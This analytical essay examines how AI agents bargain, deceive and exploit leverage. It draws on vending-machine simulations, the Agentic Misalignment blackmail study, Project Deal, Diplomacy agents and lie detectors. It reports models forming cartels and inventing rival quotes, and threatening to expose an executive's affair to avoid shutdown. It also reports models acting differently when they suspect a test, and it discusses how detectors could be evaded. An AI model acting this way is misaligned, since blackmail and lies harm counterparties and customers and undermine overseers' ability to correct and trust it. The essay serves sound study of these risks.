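Larger models have found and used leverage when given a simulated year to run a business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year, and some suppliers are adversarial. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other, trade and send money.

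The prompt threatens the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising Anthropic's system card (its published account of safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. As in Payne's nuclear games, this makes it hard to separate what the models would do by themselves from what the prompt pushed them to do.

Futurism reports that in an early 2026 simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied doing so. When some competitors became desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. Its stronger bargaining position let it charge that markup without lying, but its denial was a lie to rivals who had relied on its advice.

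Mythos Preview went further and turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Sources in *What happens when AI runs a store*. Claude Fable 5 later planned the same thing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it describing a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

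These models created the shift in power that Fearon's argument treats as given. Claude had to offer a rival a good price while the rival could buy elsewhere, but once the rival depended on Claude for stock, it had to accept Claude's terms. The early sales are also the clearest evidence that a model can value leverage for its later use, since they helped a competitor.

Fable 5 also told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" when it had no such quote. The rice buyer invented an offer in almost the same words. In another set of business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs. Customers pay more under a cartel and take no part in the conversation that sets the price.

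Newer models did not behave steadily better or worse. Claude Opus 4.8, released shortly before Fable 5, no longer used most of these tactics. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, but had stopped lying about paying refunds and no longer used supplies to control a rival. It also made less money. In one run it considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", then decided that the simulation allowed it. This reasoning took into account the chance and consequences of being caught, but it also treated the situation as a game, so the model might be more careful with a real competitor.

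Good results did not require exploitation. Petersson described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as "basically clean" and said it won an Arena round simply by charging less.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed it, behaved less ethically. In July 2026 it competed with Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

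At $2.15, each model would earn 65 cents a bottle, and undercutting by one cent would leave Sol with 64 cents. If customers always bought from the cheapest of the three machines, Sol would go from a third of the sales to all of them and nearly triple its profit until the others noticed. Sol had no more leverage than its competitors, so it was betraying equals, and customers saved a cent a bottle.

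TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. A model that makes more truces has more to break, so these counts don't show what share of its promises each model kept. Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes when dealing with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

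Opus 5's treatment of customers is closer to the case of the tenant. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. A customer who has already paid for a faulty drink has no leverage left, and the simulation apparently did little to punish a machine that kept the money, so L in the condition for a lie to benefit the liar was close to zero.

Opus 5 still finished behind Sol. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. It also notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both reports could be accurate, because a model may be honest in most of a developer's tests and still deceive suppliers when its prompt rewards only the final bank balance.

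These results come from a few long runs per model, and the exploited parties were all simulated. They show that recent models can recognise someone else's dependence and profit from it without being specifically told to. They don't show how often a model would do this with a more moderate prompt, or where it learned the behaviour. Human writing about business has many examples of forming cartels and exploiting captive customers, and the reward for profit would encourage both.

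### A secret as leverage

Damaging information about someone can give its holder power over them. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave 16 models from several developers a version of the test in which Claude had threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

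This is manipulation without deception. The affair was real within the story, and the threat worked because the executive could believe it. Neither a rule against lying nor checking the facts would have protected him.

The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and the researchers placed the secret where the models would find it. The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. It may behave worse when it thinks a real person is at stake. But because the researchers grouped the trials by the model's own statements, the gap could also mean that the model tended to accept the story when it was heading towards blackmail.

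All five models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since trained Claude against this behaviour, with the results described earlier. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how current models behave. But they show that some assistants, without any training on bargaining, could work out how much a secret mattered to its owner and demand something in return for keeping it.

### When one side has the better agent

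A skill gap can shift money from one side to the other even without deception, threats or dependence. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents first interviewed the employees about what they wanted, then bargained without further human involvement.

The experiment ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everybody had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

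Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents as both sellers and buyers. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

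The people with the weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, on a scale where 4 was neutral, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

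Anthropic didn't measure lying, so the price gaps are evidence about skill, not deception. The sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests how a gap could arise without lying. Opus asked $60 for it and let several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. The agents did sometimes say false things. One blamed a delay on moving into a new place, much as Cicero once blamed a girlfriend. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a person online, and the remark doesn't seem to have gained it any advantage.

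The setting was also gentle. The participants were colleagues, none of them urgently needed to sell, and they were spending money they had just been given. If a few dollars can go unnoticed there, a larger loss could go unnoticed by a tenant who sees only one offer. To notice it, she would need to know what a better agent could have got her, and she can't learn that from a single negotiation.

One small experiment suggests that a model may also become less honest when its opponents are weaker. In *So Long Sucker*, a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, a player has to betray an ally to win. An informal online post, *So Long Sucker* (2026), describes 162 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B.

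In the longer games, Gemini won 90% of the time. It repeatedly proposed an "alliance bank", in which it would hold its allies' chips and return them later, and then announced that the bank had closed. It often relied on omission and official-sounding language instead of outright falsehoods. When four copies of Gemini played each other in 16 games, they never mentioned the bank. They agreed to take turns instead, and each seat won about equally often.

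According to the post, Gemini cooperates with its equals and exploits the weak. If this is right, a developer who tested a model only against capable opponents would miss the exploitation. But the equals here were copies of Gemini, and four copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. They may settle on turn-taking more easily than a mixed group would, and a copy may have avoided proposing a bank because it would itself refuse to join one. Testing Gemini against a different model of equal strength would show whether the cooperation came from equal skill or from playing against copies.

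The opponents were also very weak. A reader who tried the game found that Kimi invented facts about who held which chips and claimed that players had been knocked out when everyone was still in. Gemini often told other players "You're hallucinating". The post treats this phrase as manipulative, but with opponents like these it must sometimes have been true. The ranking reversed in short games, where GPT-OSS won 67% of the time and Gemini won 9%. Another reader pointed out that a game can require betrayal without requiring deception, since players could openly bargain over the risk of being betrayed. The study is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

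AI systems may already be much better than people at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasion is only part of bargaining, and a system can persuade people with good arguments rather than lies. But a listener who finds a system's true claims convincing will probably find its false ones convincing too. In the condition for a lie to benefit the agent, this lowers p and perhaps raises g, because a convincing agent can ask for more.

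### What people authorise their agents to do

The stronger party in a bargain is often a person or company giving instructions to an agent, and some people may authorise conduct that they would avoid in person. Researchers wrote the instructions in *LLM Rationalis?* and the vending simulations. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public what they would allow an agent to do.

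Mell and colleagues gave 741 Americans a list of 17 negotiating tactics and asked how willing they would be to authorise each, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Some participants imagined bargaining for themselves, and others imagined programming an agent to do it. Those with an agent endorsed deceptive tactics slightly more, at 4.17 on average compared with 3.86. Their second, smaller study found a similar difference (4.00 and 3.74), but it was not statistically significant. By contrast, earlier work by de Melo and colleagues found that people treated others more fairly through an agent than in person.

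Among people who imagined bargaining in person, experienced negotiators endorsed deception more than beginners did, but experience made no significant difference among those who imagined programming an agent. Programming an agent may therefore make beginners more comfortable with tactics that experienced negotiators already accept.

The "deception" score, however, combines misrepresentation with withholding information and with shows of anger or disappointment. In the first study, people rated withholding at 5.09 and misrepresentation at 3.69. Keeping one's limit private is not deceptive by the definition used here, so the combined score overstates how willing people were to deceive.

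In a third study, 190 people chose tactics for their agent, spent ten minutes bargaining with a program that supposedly represented someone else, and then chose again. Half of the programs opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while the others made fair offers throughout. None lied or withheld information. People who faced the tough programs averaged about 25 points, compared with 30 for those who faced the fair ones.

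Endorsement of deception then fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among people who faced a fair opponent, and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who faced a tough one. Taken separately, the fall was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but the rise was not (p = 0.16), although Mell and colleagues stress the rise. The better-supported conclusion is that fair treatment made people less willing to have their agents deceive others. Whether the program was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

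These answers come from a questionnaire that predates current language models, and an agent may not do what its owner endorses. In Project Deal, owners who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't get significantly better prices once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered much more. But in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, all the agents used the same model, and their instructions led to very different results. Those participants wrote their instructions to compete, while the owners in Project Deal, who were Anthropic employees, gave theirs in interviews of less than ten minutes.

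The studies suggest that a casual request to "negotiate hard" may have little effect, but a carefully written strategy can have a large one. A landlord's company has the time and motive to write such a strategy, while a tenant, if she has an agent, will probably give it only a sentence of instructions.

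## What restrains deception and betrayal

Developers, opponents and governments can each try to restrain a bargaining agent. Filtering lies out of the records, as Cicero's makers did for one of its models, affects only what an agent copies, and later reward training can bring deception back. Most other restraints change whether the agent gains by lying. Penalties and the prospect of further dealings increase what a liar loses when caught (L in the earlier condition). Detectors increase the chance of being caught (p), and training against dishonesty gives the agent a reason not to lie even when nobody would find out (k).

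### Punishing broken agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, measured the effect of penalties in games where players made formal agreements instead of conversing. The DeepMind researchers took agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, but had never negotiated, and gave them two ways to agree on the next turn's moves.

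Under the simpler negotiation protocol, two agents could promise each other peace, which meant not attacking the other's units, occupying its supply centres or helping anyone else do so. Under the other protocol, each agent proposed exact moves for both sides, and they had a deal only if both chose the same proposal. To find good proposals, the agents simulated the next turn many times and looked for moves that made the product of the two sides' gains large, as in Nash's bargaining solution.

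When agreements were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate, and agents that could agree only on peace won up to 1.56 times as often.

The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. Before each move, these "deviators" considered several options and picked the one with the best expected result for themselves, assuming their partners would keep the deal. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements and never reacted when others broke theirs.

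The researchers tried two defences. In one, an agent whose partner had broken a deal ignored that partner's proposals for the rest of the game. In the other, the agent punished the deviator by choosing moves with the highest value of

V(own) − α · V(deviator),

where each V is a chance of winning and α, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight given to punishment. Suppose one move gives the punisher a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 17% and 20%. The scores are −0.10 and −0.03, so the punisher chooses the second move, giving up three percentage points of its own to take ten from the deviator.

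When these sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did. Ignoring deviators worked less well, but it still reduced their advantage and sometimes reversed it.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cleverer deviator, which kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were weak enough that they could do little in return. They adjusted both thresholds so that the deviator won as often as possible against six sanctioning agents.

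The resulting agent kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves. In the peace version, the games in which it broke an agreement lasted 101 turns on average, and it first broke one around turn 82. It won 53% of those games, but much of that success probably came from its strong position beforehand. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than each sanctioning agent, or about 14.5% of games compared with 14.3% if every game had one winner.

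Sanctions therefore prevented nearly all betrayals except those against players who could no longer retaliate. This is discouraging for weak parties, because the deviator looked for weakness when deciding when to betray. A tenant with nowhere else to go, for example, is unable to retaliate from the start.

Like this agent, people tend to keep their promises in *Diplomacy* until one decisive late betrayal, but the agent didn't copy its timing from them. The researchers chose the factors it would consider, and tuning for wins determined when it broke its promises. Kramár and colleagues suggest that people and agents arrive at the same strategy because the game rewards it.

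Punishing a broken agreement leaves the punisher worse off, so an agent that keeps learning to win may stop punishing, or start breaking agreements itself. The researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents was nearly but not fully stable. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, could help.

It was also easier for their agents to check that agreements were kept than it would be for a real bargainer, because each agreement covered only the next turn and listed exactly what it allowed, and every move became public. Cicero's promise to defend England "if anyone invades" would have been much harder to check.

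### Meeting the same party again

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms in two-player games that continued for an unknown number of rounds. One algorithm, S++, did well by all their measures. They then enabled S++ to send and understand simple messages, and called the new version S#.

S# has a set of ready-made strategies and an aspiration level, roughly the average payoff it has come to expect. It sets aside any strategy that seems unable to reach that level and prefers those that fit its partner's latest proposal. After following a strategy for a few rounds, it adjusts its aspiration level based on the payoffs it received. Its messages come from the strategy it is following, so it typically does what it proposes. It can still break a promise, because it may change strategy after making one.

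In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Allowing messages doubled how often people cooperated, both with each other and with S#. Both kinds of pair cooperated at about the same rate, while two copies of S# cooperated far more consistently. Many volunteers broke verbal promises or abandoned cooperation after it had begun, and abandoning it almost always reduced their own payoff. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs could have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their word and stayed loyal.

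The prisoner's dilemma that the researchers used to compare algorithms shows why the future matters. Each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5, and the partner gets nothing. Suppose that a cheated partner never cooperates again, and that after each round there is a probability d of another. On average, a player who keeps cooperating earns 3/(1 − d) in total, while one who cheats now earns 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well when

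3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d,

which means that d must be at least one half. If d is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and cheating 14. If the players will never meet again, d is zero and cheating earns 5 instead of 3.

In most house sales and many rentals, the parties are unlikely to deal with each other again. Reputation can still deter cheating if future partners hear about it, but a tenant who never learns that the other applicants were invented cannot report the deception.

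Even when two parties will interact many times, an honest agent may not be fair. Crandall and colleagues report that S++ cooperates with partners like itself but learns to exploit weaker ones. In the game of Chicken, it first tried to bully a copy of itself and became fair only when that failed. It kept bullying a simpler learning algorithm because that worked. Without messages, S# is identical to S++. When S# could send messages, it sent people more threats than they sent one another. A rule against lying would permit threats that the sender means to carry out, because they are honest.

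*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't communicate with them verbally.

### Offers that are too good to be true

A party that can't punish a liar may still avoid the harm by recognising the lie in time. *Should I Trust You?* describes a detector for *Diplomacy* called CTRL-D, which estimates what each side would gain if a proposal were a trick. Suppose Italy asks France to change its orders and promises a helpful move in return. The detector uses Cicero's value function to calculate three quantities:

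- Bait is how much better off France would be by accepting, if Italy keeps its promise.
- Switch is how much France would lose if it accepts and Italy makes a different move.
- Edge is how much Italy would gain from France's acceptance if Italy plans that different move all along.

For example, suppose France's expected score is 0.16 if it keeps to its own plan and Italy does as promised, 0.20 if France accepts Italy's proposal and Italy keeps its word, and 0.10 if France accepts and Italy betrays it. The bait is the 0.04 France expects to gain by accepting, and the switch is the 0.10 it loses if Italy betrays it. Suppose also that Italy's treacherous move would score 0.17 for Italy against France's original plan and 0.22 against the orders Italy suggested. The edge is the difference, 0.05. CTRL-D combines these three numbers with the wording of the message to predict whether the message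 is a lie.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from the twelve games in which players had marked their own lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each message directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing proposals with predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
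| Earlier detector by Peskov and colleagues | 26.3% | 17.1% |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies in the test and raised one false alarm. The language model caught more lies when it judged messages directly, but it also flagged 412 honest messages as lies. Its precision was only slightly better than the 8% that flagging messages at random would have given. However, the model, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small one from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models could do.

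CTRL-D's 95% figure comes from only 20 flagged messages. On a larger collection of games, including some with Cicero, human reviewers judged 73% of its flags correct, compared with 28% for the language model that compared proposals with predicted orders. The reviewers checked proposals against final orders, so some of the flags they judged correct were broken commitments and not necessarily lies.

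Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed in the first test, 41 contained no explicit proposal about moves. The detector has nothing to calculate when a player makes a false excuse or falsely declares loyalty. Its only false alarm was a promise that Germany kept. CTRL-D correctly calculated that Germany could gain by betraying Russia, but wrongly flagged the promise as a lie.

In the earlier example, the penalty for being caught was four times the gain from a successful lie, so a 20% chance of being caught was enough to discourage lying. CTRL-D catches 23.8% of lies, which would just suffice if every flag led to the full penalty. If the penalty and the gain were equal, it would have to catch more than half of them. An agent trained against CTRL-D could also learn to favour lies the detector misses. The researchers acknowledge that such work may help future systems hide deception, and they haven't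 yet tested whether the warnings help people during a game.

Outside *Diplomacy*, the detector would need a good estimate of what each side stands to gain. A first-time rice seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, and the buyer's claim that the next stall's price is 1.40 isn't about anything the buyer will do later. The seller could check that claim better by phoning the stall. The method seems better suited to offers that include a promise to be kept later, such as a discount in return for future orders.

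### Rules trained into the agent

Someone who will never discover a lie depends on the agent's own equivalent of scruples, which developers try to instil through written principles.

A rule that an assistant must be honest with its user leaves open what it owes the other party in a negotiation. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards that party without representing their interests, and creating a misleading impression through true statements counts as deception. A Claude agent could therefore keep its user's limit private, but it shouldn't misstate the limit or invent a rival offer. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec express the rule against lying mainly as a duty not to mislead the user, and allow explicit instructions to override it, so it is less clear what an agent owes the other party.

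In the grocery and vending simulations, Claude models misstated limits and invented quotes, which fell well short of Anthropic's standard. They may sometimes have treated the exercise as a game, but a company that deploys an agent to make money gives it much the same goal as those prompts.

A better test of the written rules would count the false claims the same agent makes to the other side when it bargains for users who ask for honesty, users who ask only for the best price, and users who ask it to lie. If the agent were honest only when its user asked for honesty, that honesty would give the other side little protection.

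The user's instructions matter because a machine may be easier to recruit for dishonest work than a person. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which delegating a task to machines increased dishonesty, and machines carried out requests to cheat far more often than people did. People could also get machines to cheat without saying exactly what they wanted. A human agent can restrain a dishonest employer by refusing to lie, and replacing that person with a program removes this restraint unless developers have trained the program to refuse too.

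The effects of such training may also not last through later training. In the grocery experiment, training for profit lowered a model's honesty scores. A developer who trains a bargaining agent on prices would therefore need to retest its honesty afterwards, and perhaps penalise false claims in the reward.

### Agents that follow a treaty

Governments could use a similar approach to make their promises harder to break. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for possible conflicts with the treaty, consider how the relevant provisions could apply, and consult other rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance that the action was a breach and refuse if it exceeded an agreed limit.

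The proposal is partly a response to what the article calls "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government but have no regard for its legal commitments. Such an agent might break a treaty without being ordered to because it judged that the government would benefit. Other states couldn't tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even a government that meant to comply would have trouble convincing them that it would.

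Treaty-following agents might also help with the problem Fearon describes when one side grows stronger. A country with advanced AI may promise to share the benefits with one that lags behind, then lose its reason to keep the promise as the gap widens. The promise would be easier to believe if the stronger country's agents would keep delivering the benefits and refuse orders to stop. However, that country could still replace or retrain its agents, so the weaker one would need a way to verify which agents the stronger one was running.

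Loopholes are the other serious difficulty. A clever AI agent working for a state could reason that the treaty doesn't bind it because it never signed the treaty, international law doesn't treat it as an agent of the state that did, and nobody aligned it to the national laws implementing the treaty. A clause naming the covered AI systems would close this loophole. The article's preferred solution is broader and would have the law attribute the agents' actions to the states that deploy them.

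Similar gaps could appear anywhere in the text, as they did in SEATO's treaty. The article suggests that agents could follow far longer and more detailed treaties than people can, and that these could address likely loopholes in advance. But *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that efforts to remove ambiguity can make international law harder to apply to new technologies. Even a treaty that forbids every tactic known today may not cover one that an agent invents later.

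The scheme also faces technical obstacles. Models tend to tell their users what they want to hear, so an agent might stretch its reading of the treaty to favour its own government. Its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and it might comply only when it suspects it is being tested. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that today's agents are probably too unreliable for the scheme.

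In ordinary commerce, the law has a more basic gap. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law places duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons, so an agent told to "follow the law" has no duties of its own to follow. The treaty proposal avoids this problem by using the treaty's text to limit the agent's conduct, whether or not the agent has legal duties.

Laws that require bad intentions could also miss deception that an agent learns by itself. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* proposes a definition of perfidy between military AI systems, in which one system imitates a protected signal to make another hold its fire, then exploits this to harm people. The definition covers deliberate bad faith by designers or operators, but not behaviour that emerges without it. A commercial rule with the same limit would cover a company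 that ordered its agent to invent rival offers, but might not cover one that rewarded its agent for low prices and never checked how it got them.

### Whether an honest agent loses

One objection to all these restraints is that an honest agent will lose to deceptive rivals, so no company will want one. Experiments by Kramár and colleagues support this objection for agents that are both honest and trusting, which lost to deviators by two or three to one. But the sanctioning agents also kept every agreement, and they won more often than deviators when sanctioning agents were in the majority. Honest agents did badly when they kept dealing with partners who had cheated them, but an agent can stop dealing with cheaters and still be honest.

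How well punishment restrains betrayal depends partly on how many agents punish it. An honest agent surrounded by agents that break agreements has few reliable partners and many opponents to punish, and each punishment hurts its own results. Among agents that punish betrayal, the best agreement-breaking agent the researchers could build gained almost nothing.

In the vending simulations, better-behaved models earned less in some cases and won in others. The models also differed in general ability, so the results don't show the effect of honesty itself.

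The objection is stronger when the competitors don't bargain with each other. Suppose two rental companies use AI agents, and only one lets its agent invent other applicants. If the lie adds $20 to the monthly rent of 1,000 tenants and none of them finds out, the dishonest company earns an extra $240,000 a year. The honest company can't punish it by refusing to deal, because the two don't do business with each other, and the tenants don't know they were deceived. A legal duty of honesty on both companies would remove the honest one's disadvantage, but only if a regulator could check the agents' messages against the real applications.
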